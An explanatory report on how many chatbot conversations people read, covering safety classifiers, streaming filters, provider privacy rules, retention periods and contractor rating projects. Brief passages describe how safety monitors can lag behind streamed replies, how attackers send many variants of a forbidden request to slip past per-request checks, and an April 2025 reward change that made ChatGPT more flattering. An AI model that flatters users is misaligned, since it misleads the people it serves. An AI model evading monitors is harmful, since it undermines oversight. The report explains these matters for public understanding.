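# How many chatbot conversations people read, and whether people could check replies before they are shown

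## Where a person can enter a chatbot conversation

A chatbot answers typed messages with text from a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of writing to predict the next word. OpenAI runs ChatGPT, Anthropic runs Claude and Google runs Gemini. These providers say that people may read some of their users' chatbot conversations, but they rarely say how many. Any such reading counts as human review, whether the person reads one line or the whole conversation. Some reviewers rate the model's answers so that the provider can improve them (quality review), while others look for misuse or danger and act on it (safety review).

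In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot is doing when it responds. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an analysis of their data, 28% chose the right answer, that the system guesses the next words from patterns it has learned. Another 6% thought that a human in the background writes each answer.

The 6% are wrong about who writes the replies. A weaker version of their belief is harder to dismiss, which is that the program writes them while someone at the company watches and steps in when it goes wrong. Whether a deployed chatbot behaves well because people watch it, or because of its training and automatic filters, depends largely on where along a message's path a person could read it and what that person could still change.

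### The path of one message

When a user presses Enter, the message travels to the provider's servers, where automatic checks usually run first. Some only test whether the input is valid. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, lists an error code for invalid input. Other checks use a classifier, a program that scores text for a category such as threats of violence. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one from Alibaba's Qwen team that receives the message at the same time as the chatbot's model. The classifier attaches a safety label, which the surrounding software uses to continue or end the conversation.

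The model then builds its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Google's *An overview of the Gemini app* gives the example of "peanut butter and", after which "jelly" is far more probable than "shoelace". The software picks one of the likely next tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

A provider can hold a reply back until it is complete, or stream it, showing each piece as the model produces it. OpenAI's *Streaming responses*, another developers' guide, shows a joke arriving in pieces, beginning with "Why", "don't", "scientists", "trust", "atoms". When the user reads those words, the model hasn't yet written the punchline, so neither a person nor a program could have checked it.

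Showing a reply as it is generated makes the output harder to check. OpenAI warns developers that partial text is harder to moderate, and the moderation scores it offers with a reply arrive only once the full text is available. *NExT-Guard* (2026) argues that checking the finished reply is too late because a single unsafe token is enough to expose the user.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* offers customers of Amazon's cloud service two ways to filter a reply as it streams. The software can hold each chunk of text until a filter has scanned it, which adds delay. Or it can send each chunk immediately and scan it in the background, but then the user may see something bad before the filter blocks the chunks that follow. Classifiers that score every token let less of that text through. When one of these classifiers stops a reply from Claude, the stream ends with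 a machine-readable code; in Anthropic's sample, the text breaks off after "Hello..". Refusals that the model itself has learned to write arrive as ordinary sentences instead.

According to Google, Gemini drafts several versions of a reply, each draft goes through a safety check, and the system ranks the drafts that pass and displays the best one. Google describes no human involvement until afterwards, when human evaluators assess quality.

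Finally, the provider stores the conversation. After that, people can read it only while the provider keeps that copy, a time called the retention period.

### Flags, precision and recall

A flag is a mark that singles out a conversation for further action. A user's report can set one, and so can a classifier. *PGuard* (2026), which presents a classifier for text and images, gives an exact rule for the second case. At each token the classifier estimates the probability that the text so far belongs to an unsafe category, and it sets a flag when

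P(category | text so far) ≥ threshold for that category.

Users' messages and the model's replies have separate thresholds for flagging. The operator chooses whether a flag produces a report, interrupts the reply or steers it. Steering can change the reply without a person reading anything. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware. The system can then add instructions to the system prompt, the text that the model receives before the user's words.

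How well this works depends on what share of real threats the classifier flags and what share of its flags are correct. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 messages contain a threat of violence. The classifier flags 20 messages, and 8 of those are real threats, so it catches 8 of the 10 threats and wrongly flags 12 other messages.

- Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are threats: 8 out of 20, or 40%.
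- Recall is the share of real threats that the classifier flags: 8 out of 10, or 80%.

A reviewer who opens every flag reads 20 messages, 12 of them harmless, and never sees the 2 threats the classifier missed. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because the classifier gets 986 of the 1,000 messages right, while a program that never flagged anything would get 990 right.

Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. If 60 flags include all 10 threats, recall is 100% and precision is 17%, but the reviewer has three times as much to read, so the choice of threshold also determines the reviewers' workload. Precision is lower for rare categories. With the original error rates, if only 1 message in 1,000 is a real threat, the classifier still flags about 12 harmless messages, and precision falls to roughly 6%.

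The share that people read also depends on whether messages or conversations are counted. If the 1,000 messages make up 100 conversations and the 20 flagged messages fall in 15 of them, a reviewer has opened 2% of the messages and 15% of the conversations. A provider could accurately publish either figure.

Real classifiers do better than the invented one above, at least on test sets. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives an F1 score of 81.3% for the company's internal classifier, Safety Reasoner, on a public set of user queries to a chatbot. (F1 combines precision and recall; the invented classifier would score 53%.) That score does not apply to live use, where the category may be much rarer. Safety Reasoner is also slow and expensive to run, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select what it assesses, and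 sometimes runs it in the background while the user is already getting the reply.

### What each reader can still change

| Point of entry | When the person reads | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Before the user sees the reply | This reply, the account, a later version of the model |
| Review after a flag | After the flagged text exists, usually after the user has seen the reply | The account, a later version of the model |
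| Review after a user's report or feedback | After the user has seen the reply | The account, a later version of the model |
| Sample for quality review | After the conversation, while the provider keeps it | A later version of the model |
| Legal request | After the conversation, while the provider keeps it | Nothing in the chatbot; the effects fall on the user's life outside it |

Only the review in the top row can change the reply that the user gets. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to have a person review outputs before use wherever possible, especially in high-stakes fields and for code. This suits an office where someone reads a drafted letter before posting it, because the letter doesn't have to go out immediately. In a live chat the user is waiting, so whether review is practical depends on how fast the replies come.

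A reviewer who opens a flagged chat has more context than the classifier had. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes reviewers who look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag or pass the case on for closer human review, and OpenAI bans the account if it finds a serious violation. A quick ban would prevent the next reply, but the user would already have the earlier ones on screen.

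User reports cover a different set of conversations because users choose which ones to report. They can report a wrong or insulting answer that no classifier has a category for, but a user who asked for something harmful and got it has little reason to complain. OpenAI recommends that developers have a human monitor the reporting channel for their own products.

Quality review takes longer to affect replies but reaches more users. Reviewers, often contractors, rate replies. Google explains that people's preferences between replies train a reward model, a program that scores text, and those scores then guide the training of the chatbot's model. A rating therefore slightly influences the replies that every later user gets, but it does not help the person whose chat was reviewed during that conversation. Safety findings can also influence training. Anthropic's safeguards staff work with its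 training teams on problems that their systems flag, and the fix may be an updated reward model or just a new system prompt, which does not require a new model.

When a government body demands user data through a legal request, an investigator with no connection to the provider may end up reading the conversation. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page directs readers to transparency reports on such requests.

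Anthropic uses software to summarise individual stored chats, then analyses the summaries for signs of trouble across an account. An employee who sees only a summary has not read the conversation, so a count of human review should not include this analysis.

### What watching, training and filters would each lead us to expect

If chatbots behaved well because people were watching live, their behaviour should get worse where nobody can watch, such as in a copy of the model running on a private computer. It should also get worse at night or during a surge of users, when there are fewer reviewers per chat. If reviewers approved replies before release, long replies should take noticeably longer to appear, because someone would have to read them.

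If training causes the behaviour, it should continue even when there are no observers, and it should change when the provider releases a new version. Automatic filters should leave signs such as replies that stop mid-sentence and mistakes that no human reader would make.

Outsiders can run the private-copy test because OpenAI has released models for anyone to download. OpenAI's 2025 evaluations include one of these, gpt-oss-120b, and no reviewer at the company sees what a downloaded copy writes. On a standard set of forbidden requests, the model avoided unsafe output in 96.7% to 100% of cases, depending on the category. On a harder set, with long exchanges closer to real use, it did so in 69.2% to 96.7% of cases, with the lowest rate for non-violent illicit requests. So training alone can account for a lot of good behaviour, but on hard cases it still leaves some unsafe replies that filters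 or people might catch. OpenAI ran these tests itself and used language models to grade the answers. The model is also well over a year older than the ones that now power ChatGPT.

Behaviour also changes between model versions. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handles difficult requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests came from real use and from testers who try to provoke failures. This is what one would expect if the training explanation is right, but it is weaker evidence than the downloadable models provide, because comparing two models doesn't show how many people watch either one.

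A reporter ran into a filter in June 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts that the question "What is protein?" made the system downgrade the user from the new Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model. A person reading that question would probably not have seen a danger in it.

The explanations can overlap. Reviewers' ratings go into training, so some of the chatbot behavior that seems to come from training alone reflects conversations people read months ago. The remaining dispute is whether anyone reads conversations as they happen and could step in.

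### Three kinds of evidence

Outsiders cannot see the review queues, so they have to rely on three kinds of evidence. One is what a provider discloses. The provider knows the facts but chooses which to publish, and its pages may be old. Google, for example, last updated its overview of Gemini in July 2024. The wording can also be vague. A statement that people "may" read chats does not specify how many they read.

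Reporters and courts also establish facts through interviews, internal documents, sworn testimony or simple tests, and can bring out things that a provider left unsaid. Their findings tend to cover one project or case and can go out of date very quickly. For example, the protein question was getting a normal answer by the time Understanding AI published its article.

Multiplying the number of reviewers by the number of conversations each can read in a day gives a ceiling on daily human review, regardless of what the provider has disclosed. A bad guess about staffing or reading speed could make this estimate wrong by a factor of ten. An error that large is often tolerable. If the estimated ceiling is one conversation in 100,000, for example, nearly all conversations would go unread even if the true ceiling were ten times higher.

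## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say about who may read a chat

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish rules on who may open a user's conversation, but they spread them across privacy policies, help pages and developers' documents. Someone who reads only one reassuring page can get the wrong idea. This section compares the rules on who may read conversations, for what purpose, from which accounts, with which identifiers removed and for how long, and on what an opt-out stops. The rules differ a lot between personal and business accounts, so the section covers personal accounts first.

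### Who may read, and for what purpose

On its help page for consumer accounts, as it stood in December 2026, OpenAI gives four reasons for which authorised staff and outside service providers may access what users write:

- investigating abuse or a security incident
- answering a support request, or fixing a fault in the product
- handling legal matters
- improving the models, unless the user has opted out

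The first of these is safety review and the last is quality review. In the support case, a user who complains that ChatGPT mishandled a conversation may prompt someone to read it. People outside OpenAI may also read chats, because the company says it may send selected portions of content to service providers for safety purposes and for data annotation (labelling text so that a model can learn from it).

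Google says more directly, in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, that human reviewers, some of them employed by service providers, do review some of the data it collects, not just that they may. The reviewers judge whether Gemini's replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. People also review chats for safety and for violations of Google's terms.

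On a page about protecting personal data, Anthropic tells consumers that its employees cannot access conversations by default, with two exceptions. Employees may see a chat if the user agrees to share it as part of giving feedback, and designated members of the Trust & Safety team, but no other employees, may review chats to enforce the company's usage policy. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* adds a group that the first page does not mention. If the user lets Anthropic use chats to improve Claude, "a small number of personnel involved in model training" have access to them.

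The shorter list may be older. Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default until autumn 2025. Before then, it wrote in *Who can view my conversations?* that a limited number of staff had access, and only for "explicit business purposes". The current wording is more specific about who the readers are, but those readers can now draw on far more chats.

### Whether the reader can tell whose chat it is

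Google disconnects chats from the user's account before it sends them to service providers. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID, such as an email address, before anyone reviews a chat for training, and uses software to filter or obscure sensitive details. OpenAI's consumer page has no comparable promise about human access, and OpenAI mentions de-identified chats there only to explain why some of them remain after deletion.

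These promises are narrower than they sound. Google's covers chats sent to service providers and doesn't specify what Google's own employees can see. Anthropic's appears in its description of training, and it would be hard to extend to safety review, because a reviewer who may have to ban someone needs some way to find that person's account.

Removing the account name from a chat doesn't change its text. If a user pastes in a CV, the name, address and employment history in it stay in the chat, though a good filter might remove them. OpenAI and Google both warn users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

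### How long the text stays readable

People can review a chat only for as long as the company keeps it. When a ChatGPT user deletes a chat, OpenAI erases it within 30 days, unless the company has already unlinked the chat from the account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. OpenAI may keep temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

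Google deletes a user's Gemini activity after 18 months by default, and the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. If the user turns off the Keep Activity setting, Google still stores new chats for 72 hours. But once a human reviewer has seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it from their account.

Anthropic also has a longer schedule for chats that attract attention. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets out these periods for personal accounts:

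- up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat
- up to 5 years, in de-identified form, if the user allows training
- 5 years for data that comes with feedback, such as a click on the thumbs-down button
- up to 2 years for the text of a chat that its automated systems flag as a violation of its usage policy
- up to 7 years for the classifier's scores on that chat

The seven-year figure applies to the classifier's score for a conversation, not to the conversation itself. Anthropic normally keeps the text for no more than two years, so someone who looks up a score in year five can learn that the classifier suspected a violation but normally can't check the text to see whether it was right.

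A court can override any of these periods. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep even temporary and deleted chats. OpenAI later won back users' ability to delete chats, but by November it was resisting another demand in its lawsuit with The New York Times. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), the newspaper had first sought 1.4 billion conversations and now wanted 20 million. OpenAI had drawn these at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. The newspaper's outside lawyers and their technical consultants would have access, though OpenAI said it was removing personal details first.

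The lawyers with access to the 20 million chats would presumably search them with software and read only the results. Reading every chat, at one minute each, would take one person about 333,000 hours, or roughly 170 years of full-time work.

### What an opt-out stops

At all three companies, opting out mainly affects training. When a ChatGPT user opts out, three of OpenAI's four reasons for access still apply. Turning off Keep Activity stops people from reviewing future Gemini chats to improve Google's services, but Google still uses human reviewers to protect itself, its users and the public.

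If a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google collects context that can include the last 24 hours of that user's chats. Specially trained teams review this material, and Google may keep what they reviewed for up to three years. Most people probably don't expect that a complaint about one reply could let reviewers read a whole day's conversations.

Even after a user opts out, Anthropic will use a chat to improve its models if its systems flag the chat for safety review or if the user reports it, according to a privacy policy clause quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that archives company policies. On its help page, Anthropic describes its use of flagged chats more narrowly, as improving its internal safety models, detecting harmful content, enforcing its policies and doing safety research.

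Many users never open the settings, so the default matters. Anthropic used to train on a consumer's chats only if the user had switched this on. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes how Anthropic reversed that default in August 2025, so that under the new terms it may train on chats unless the user switches this off. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* presents the same change as something users can "choose to allow". The new terms took effect on 8 October 2025, after a short delay.

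Opting out also doesn't undo past training or review. After a user turns the setting off, Anthropic leaves old chats out of future training but doesn't remove them from training runs in progress or from finished models. Google keeps chats that service providers have already reviewed.

| Question | OpenAI (ChatGPT, personal) | Anthropic (Claude, personal) | Google (Gemini, personal) |
|---|---|---|---|
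| Who may read? | Authorised staff and service providers | Trust & Safety staff; a few training staff if the user allows training | Reviewers at Google and at its service providers |
| Which identifiers go first? | No promise on the help page | The user ID, before review for training | The link to the account, before chats go to service providers |
| How long does an ordinary chat last? | Up to 30 days after deletion | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to 5 years, de-identified, with training allowed | 18 months by default; 72 hours with Keep Activity off |
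| How long if it drew attention? | Longer for security or legal reasons, with no fixed limit | Up to 2 years after a flag; 5 years after feedback | Up to 3 years after human review |
| What does an opt-out stop? | Access to improve the models | Training on chats that nobody reported and no classifier flagged | Review to improve services, unless the user sends feedback |
| What continues anyway? | Access for abuse, support and legal matters | Policy enforcement; use of flagged and reported chats | Review to protect Google, users and the public |
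| What share do people read? | No count or percentage | No count or percentage | No count or percentage |
| Date of the rules | December 2026 | Help pages undated; latest policy change 8 July 2026 | 27 March and 5 May 2026 |

### What "may", "limited" and "a subset" tell a reader

None of the three companies states what share of chats people read, and their wording makes the omission easy to miss. OpenAI's "may access" would be accurate whether a company read one chat in a hundred or one in ten million. Google's "a subset of chats" is a bit more informative because it confirms that people read some chats, but it could mean any share short of all of them.

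OpenAI refers to a "limited number of authorized OpenAI personnel" and Anthropic to a "small number of personnel". Both phrases describe how many people may read chats, but neither indicates how many chats those people read. A hypothetical team of 20 people, each opening 100 chats a day for 250 working days a year, would open 500,000 chats a year. Both descriptions would fit that team, and would still fit if it opened only 500.

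The companies must have better figures than this. OpenAI says it monitors and logs all access to user content, so it could presumably count how many conversations its staff opened last month. It doesn't publish that number, perhaps because a large one would alarm users or a small one might encourage people who want to misuse the product.

The documents are more useful on whether someone approves every reply before the user sees it. If someone did, people would be reading every chat, and Anthropic's statement that employees have no access by default would be false. Google would also be breaking its promise that turning off a setting keeps future chats away from the reviewers who improve its services, unless it used separate people for approval. A company could be lying, but these are public promises to very large numbers of customers, and it would be hard to keep the staff who read the messages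 from noticing that the promises were being broken.

### Business accounts

None of the consumer rules determines what happens to a chat at work. OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) excludes content that the company handles for business customers, which separate contracts govern instead. These customers include those who use its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model.

Someone at the user's employer may be the first to read a work chat. Under its Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic treats the customer as the "controller" of the data, the party that gives instructions for its use. The customer may access and export its users' conversations.

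Business terms remove most of the reason for quality review, because the providers don't train on business customers' content unless the customer agrees. OpenAI promises this for its business, education and healthcare plans and for the API. For safety review, OpenAI still keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse, and these may contain prompts, replies and classifier results. OpenAI's business privacy page from July 2026, as copied by ConductAtlas, allows access to API data for engineering support, suspected abuse and legal compliance. It also allows access by specialised outside contractors. The rules for ChatGPT Enterprise seem tighter. According to Usercentrics, a privacy software company, OpenAI's employees may open those conversations only to resolve incidents, to recover a chat with the user's permission, or where the law requires it. This is a vendor's paraphrase,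 so a customer should check it against the contract.

As of October 2026, Google promises customers of Workspace, its paid suite for organisations, that their content "is not human reviewed or otherwise used for Generative AI model training" outside their domain without permission. The words "or otherwise used" suggest that the promise concerns only review for training, in which case it doesn't rule out a person reading content to investigate abuse. Administrators decide how long the Gemini app keeps conversations, up to 36 months. Google may keep feedback for up to 18 months and uses it to fix bugs and improve safety features, but not to train the models behind the service.

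### What zero retention leaves to read

Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider stores neither the prompt nor the reply after returning the reply. This rules out nearly all later reading, because no text remains to sample for quality or to review when a pattern of misuse emerges. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that its staff cannot review such content. Automatic checks still run while the model handles the request.

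Zero-retention contracts have exceptions. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep a chat for up to two years if its automated systems flag it. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier marks as possible child sexual abuse material and has people review them, because the law requires it to report such material.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. Whether people may then read the customer's content depends on which of two types of retention applies. Under the first, which OpenAI used to call "Eyes Off", it stores the content in encrypted logs, and people don't read it unless the law requires them to. Under the second, Safety Retention, people may read whatever the classifiers flag, in order to investigate or prevent severe risks.

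In 2026 the two companies argued over whether their strongest models were safe to offer on these terms. From 9 June Anthropic required 30 days of retention for its Mythos-class models, the most capable it offers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through, and this pattern is hard to detect if each request is deleted immediately. The rule affected organisations that previously had zero retention, but not personal accounts, whose chats Anthropic already stored.

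By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations kept under the longer storage rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automatic flag, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Still, the rule made it possible for people to read conversations when there had been almost nothing to read before, and companies in regulated industries objected.

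OpenAI responded on 19 August with what it calls Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's rule. Software looks for patterns across a customer's related requests, while the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure or in storage that only the customer's keys can unlock. OpenAI receives a signal with the category and severity of the problem. Its staff don't see the text, even after a flag, unless the customer shares it, for instance to appeal a ban.

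Two weeks later Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, alongside new models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic acknowledges that human review of flags still helps to confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. Many customers wanted their own employees to do this review because they were already cleared to see privileged or confidential material, so the flags go to the customer for human review.

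In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) treats this as a reversal and links it to pressure from customers, noting that Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of the models. The headline slightly overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes models from as late as 9 November 2026, keeps 30 days as the default minimum. Eligible customers can choose zero retention on the generally available models only until the new system is ready for them.

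Anthropic says that none of the new storage and review options changes the model's behaviour, and that its real-time classifiers and usage policy apply to all traffic. If so, customers whose chats no Anthropic employee can open under these contracts get the same model as everyone else. This counts against the idea that good behaviour depends on someone at the company following the conversation, though chats that people read in the past and used in training may still influence the model.

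### OpenAI's encryption plan

Consumers have nothing like these arrangements yet. Their chats are encrypted, which protects them from thieves, but the company can decrypt them and let authorised staff read them. Messaging apps can keep the company from reading messages, because only the people in the conversation need the keys. With a chatbot, as Axios pointed out in August 2025, the provider is itself part of the conversation. The model has to process readable text to answer, and features such as long-term memory depend on continuing access to chats.

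Customers of Google Workspace, the company's suite of business products, can encrypt files with keys that Google does not hold, so no Google employee can read them. Google says this also restricts Gemini's access, because Google's systems can't read the files either.

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, said the company's long-term roadmap included client-side encryption for ChatGPT messages. OpenAI said this would make conversations inaccessible to anyone else, "even OpenAI". Fully automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious ones, such as threats to someone's life or plans to harm others, might reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers".

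Those two promises partly conflict. If OpenAI cannot read a chat, its reviewers can't either, so the design must include a way to release the text when the software escalates a case. Stuckey did not explain how that would work. Private Safety Processing avoids this problem by leaving the investigation to the customer's own security staff, but a person using ChatGPT at home has no security staff and, in the worst cases, is the one under suspicion.

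The plan would end most quality review of encrypted chats and leave a narrower safety review. It had not become the general rule by December 2026, when OpenAI still told consumers that authorised people could open their chats for any of the four reasons, including to improve its models.

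## Contractors who read chats to improve the models

OpenAI's rules let outside service providers open ChatGPT conversations to improve its models, but don't describe the work. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on 14 September, describes some of it, drawing on leaked internal documents and real prompts. OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors for this work, known internally as Project Lily, to read what users had typed, sometimes including whole conversations, and to rate and criticise the chatbot's replies.

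Cox reports that there are hundreds of contractors and calls the material a "massive stream" of prompts, without giving a number. Soon afterwards, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in their position. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent.

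### The rating task

The contractors follow a guide that OpenAI wrote. Miranda (2026), in *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas*, gives the steps:

1. The contractor reads the user's prompt and writes a short summary of what the person seems to want.
2. The contractor evaluates four replies to that prompt.
3. In each reply, the contractor marks at least three passages and explains why each one works or fails.
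4. The contractor scores the reply from 1 (unusable) to 7 (hardly any room for improvement).

Miranda was retelling 404 Media's report, so these numbers are second-hand.

If a user pastes in an angry email to a landlord and types "make this nicer", the contractor might write that the user wants to sound polite but still get the boiler fixed by Friday. The contractor might then give a 4 to a reply that keeps the deadline but adds a row of emojis, and a 2 to a charming reply that leaves out the boiler, because it fails to do what the user wanted.

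A contractor who marks three passages in each of four replies has to write at least twelve explanations per prompt. This is slow work, which limits how much of ChatGPT's traffic a few hundred people could cover. Users normally get only one reply to a message, so the contractor is probably grading mostly text that no user saw.

Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), another retelling, adds that the contractors check whether the reply answers the prompt and whether it contains condescension, emojis, flattery or stock "AI-speak". ChatGPT is allowed to write "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or to claim to know what an experience is like. This fits Cox's account, in which contractors train ChatGPT not to present itself as human and to be less sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree). Sycophancy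 is a serious matter for OpenAI because several lawsuits allege that an older model's flattery contributed to users' suicides.

The job reportedly pays more than $50 an hour, but one reviewer called it "very rote" and complained that the instructions keep changing and often conflict. If so, two contractors working a month apart could give the same reply different scores, and the model would learn some of that inconsistency.

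Project Lily's contractors flag obvious factual mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy. They work separately from the safety teams that look for threats of violence or self-harm.

### What the Privacy Filter removes

The contractors don't see usernames, but *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they can see a summary of the user's "memories", the notes ChatGPT keeps about a person between conversations. The summary appears above the prompt and sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live. Tech Times UK reports that it can also include hobbies and personal background. Even without a name, a neighbour could probably recognise a nurse in a small town who keeps bees and asks about her divorce.

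OpenAI says it first strips out personal information with Privacy Filter, a small model that it publicly released in April 2026. The model labels all the tokens of a text in one pass, and software replaces those labelled as personal information with placeholders. OpenAI lists eight categories: private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

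In OpenAI's example, Maya Chen writes to Jordan about a product launch. The filter masks both names, the launch date, a file number, and Chen's email address and phone number, but leaves the rest of the message readable.

That works well for a business email, but none of the eight categories covers an illness, a debt or an affair. If a user describes one of these, the public version of the filter would leave it in the text even when it works as intended.

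The filter also makes mistakes. On a public test set it found 98% of the personal details (its recall), and 94% of what it masked was personal (its precision). OpenAI then corrected errors in the test's labels, which raised precision to 97% and left recall almost unchanged. If a conversation contains ten personal details and the filter has an independent 2% chance of missing each one, about 18% of such conversations would reach a contractor with at least one detail showing. In practice the misses are likely to cluster, so some people, such as those with unusual names, would be exposed more often than others.

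OpenAI admits to several weaknesses:

- The filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references to private people.
- It can mask too much or too little when it has little context, especially in short texts.
- Its performance may vary with languages, scripts and naming customs that differ from its training data.

On one specialised test, extra training raised the model's F1 score from 54% to 96%. OpenAI uses a version with extra training for its own work, so the public scores don't measure how well the filter works on Project Lily's chats. The company acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can get through the filter.

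OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter "is not an anonymization tool" and recommends human review of medical, legal or financial text. For Project Lily, that would mean having another person read such chats before the contractor does.

### Raters for Claude, Gemini and Meta AI

Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. Constantin reports that the review covers users who switch the relevant setting on, but Anthropic's 2025 terms allow training unless the user switches it off. The scale of this review is unclear.

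Google hires raters through other companies. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces part of a September 2025 Guardian report that drew on interviews with ten current and former employees of one such company. According to the newspaper, Google also hires raters through Accenture and previously did so through Appen. The report described "thousands of humans" who teach chatbots the right responses in fields including medicine, architecture and astrophysics.

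Those thousands of raters may not all read users' chats. An astrophysicist, for example, can write a hard question for the model and then grade the answer, with no user involved. Google confirms in its privacy notice that some reviewers see real Gemini conversations, but it is unclear how many of the raters do.

The evidence for Meta AI, the chatbot from Facebook's parent company, comes from one worker. Nieman Lab reported in February 2025 on Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in California who took jobs through Outlier, a platform run by the data-labelling company Scale AI. She used a rubric to rate replies in real, anonymised chat histories "from products like Meta AI or ChatGPT". She usually worked in half-hour blocks, and most projects paid $17 to $20 an hour. Her account doesn't show how many people did this work for Meta, or which of the histories came from its chatbot.

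Cornelißen (2026), in *Project Lily*, points out that nobody hacked anything and that human rating is a standard part of training language models. He considers Project Lily new in its size and its use of real chats. He may be right about the size. But if Partika's description is accurate, outside raters were probably already reading real ChatGPT conversations at least a year and a half before Cox's report.

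### How a score reaches later users

Contractors read a chat after the user has received the reply, so their scores can affect only later replies, through training or tests of new versions.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three main sources of information for the company's models: the public internet, data from partners, and what users, human trainers and researchers provide. OpenAI may share this information with vendors who help develop and test the models.

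In a description quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI says it takes a model that has already learned from general text and trains it further on ideal replies written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies and training makes the kinds that earn high rewards more likely. Those rewards can come from human ratings, a technique that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all use, according to the AI Now Institute's *America Already Has an AI Underclass*.

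Project Lily's scores would suit this method. If a contractor gives four replies scores of 6, 5, 3 and 2, OpenAI gets six pairs in which one reply scored higher than the other. A reward model can learn from many such pairs to predict which reply a contractor would prefer. It can then score millions of replies that no contractor has read.

OpenAI could also use the ratings to test new versions of a model. Contractors would score replies from the current version and the new one, and the company would release the new one only if it scored higher. It is unclear how OpenAI divides Project Lily's scores between training and testing.

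Ratings can strongly affect how a chatbot behaves. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. ChatGPT then became more flattering. These ratings came from users, not contractors, but they too affected the replies other users received, through training.

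The episode is also evidence that employees weren't approving replies before users saw them. If they had been, they would probably have noticed the flattery within hours and held it back. The episode also suggests why OpenAI might pay for ratings when users provide them for free. Many people enjoy flattery and click thumbs-up on it, while a contractor with a rubric can mark it as a fault.

### Whether OpenAI told its users

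404 Media asked OpenAI to show where it tells users that people may read their chats. Constantin reports that OpenAI did not answer at first, but pointed to a help page after publication. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably wouldn't "imagine some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations.

Miranda writes that OpenAI had never stated explicitly that people read chats. But OpenAI tells users in its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* that authorised staff and service providers may access their content to improve the models. Tech Times UK cited this clause two days after Cox's report. It is unclear whether the clause was there before the investigation.

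Still, a user has to find the right page to learn that people may read chats. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations but doesn't mention that anyone reads them. The setting that controls this, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for personal accounts. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains how to turn it off but doesn't mention human readers either. Google's Gemini, by contrast, includes a line saying that humans review some saved chats.

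OpenAI does disclose the practice, but in a place where few users would look. Whether that is enough is partly a legal question in Europe. Constantin cites *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on who must tell people that their data will go to someone else. The court held that the organisation that collects the data must tell them before any transfer. The court assesses this duty from the collector's point of view, so it applies whether or not the recipient can identify anyone.

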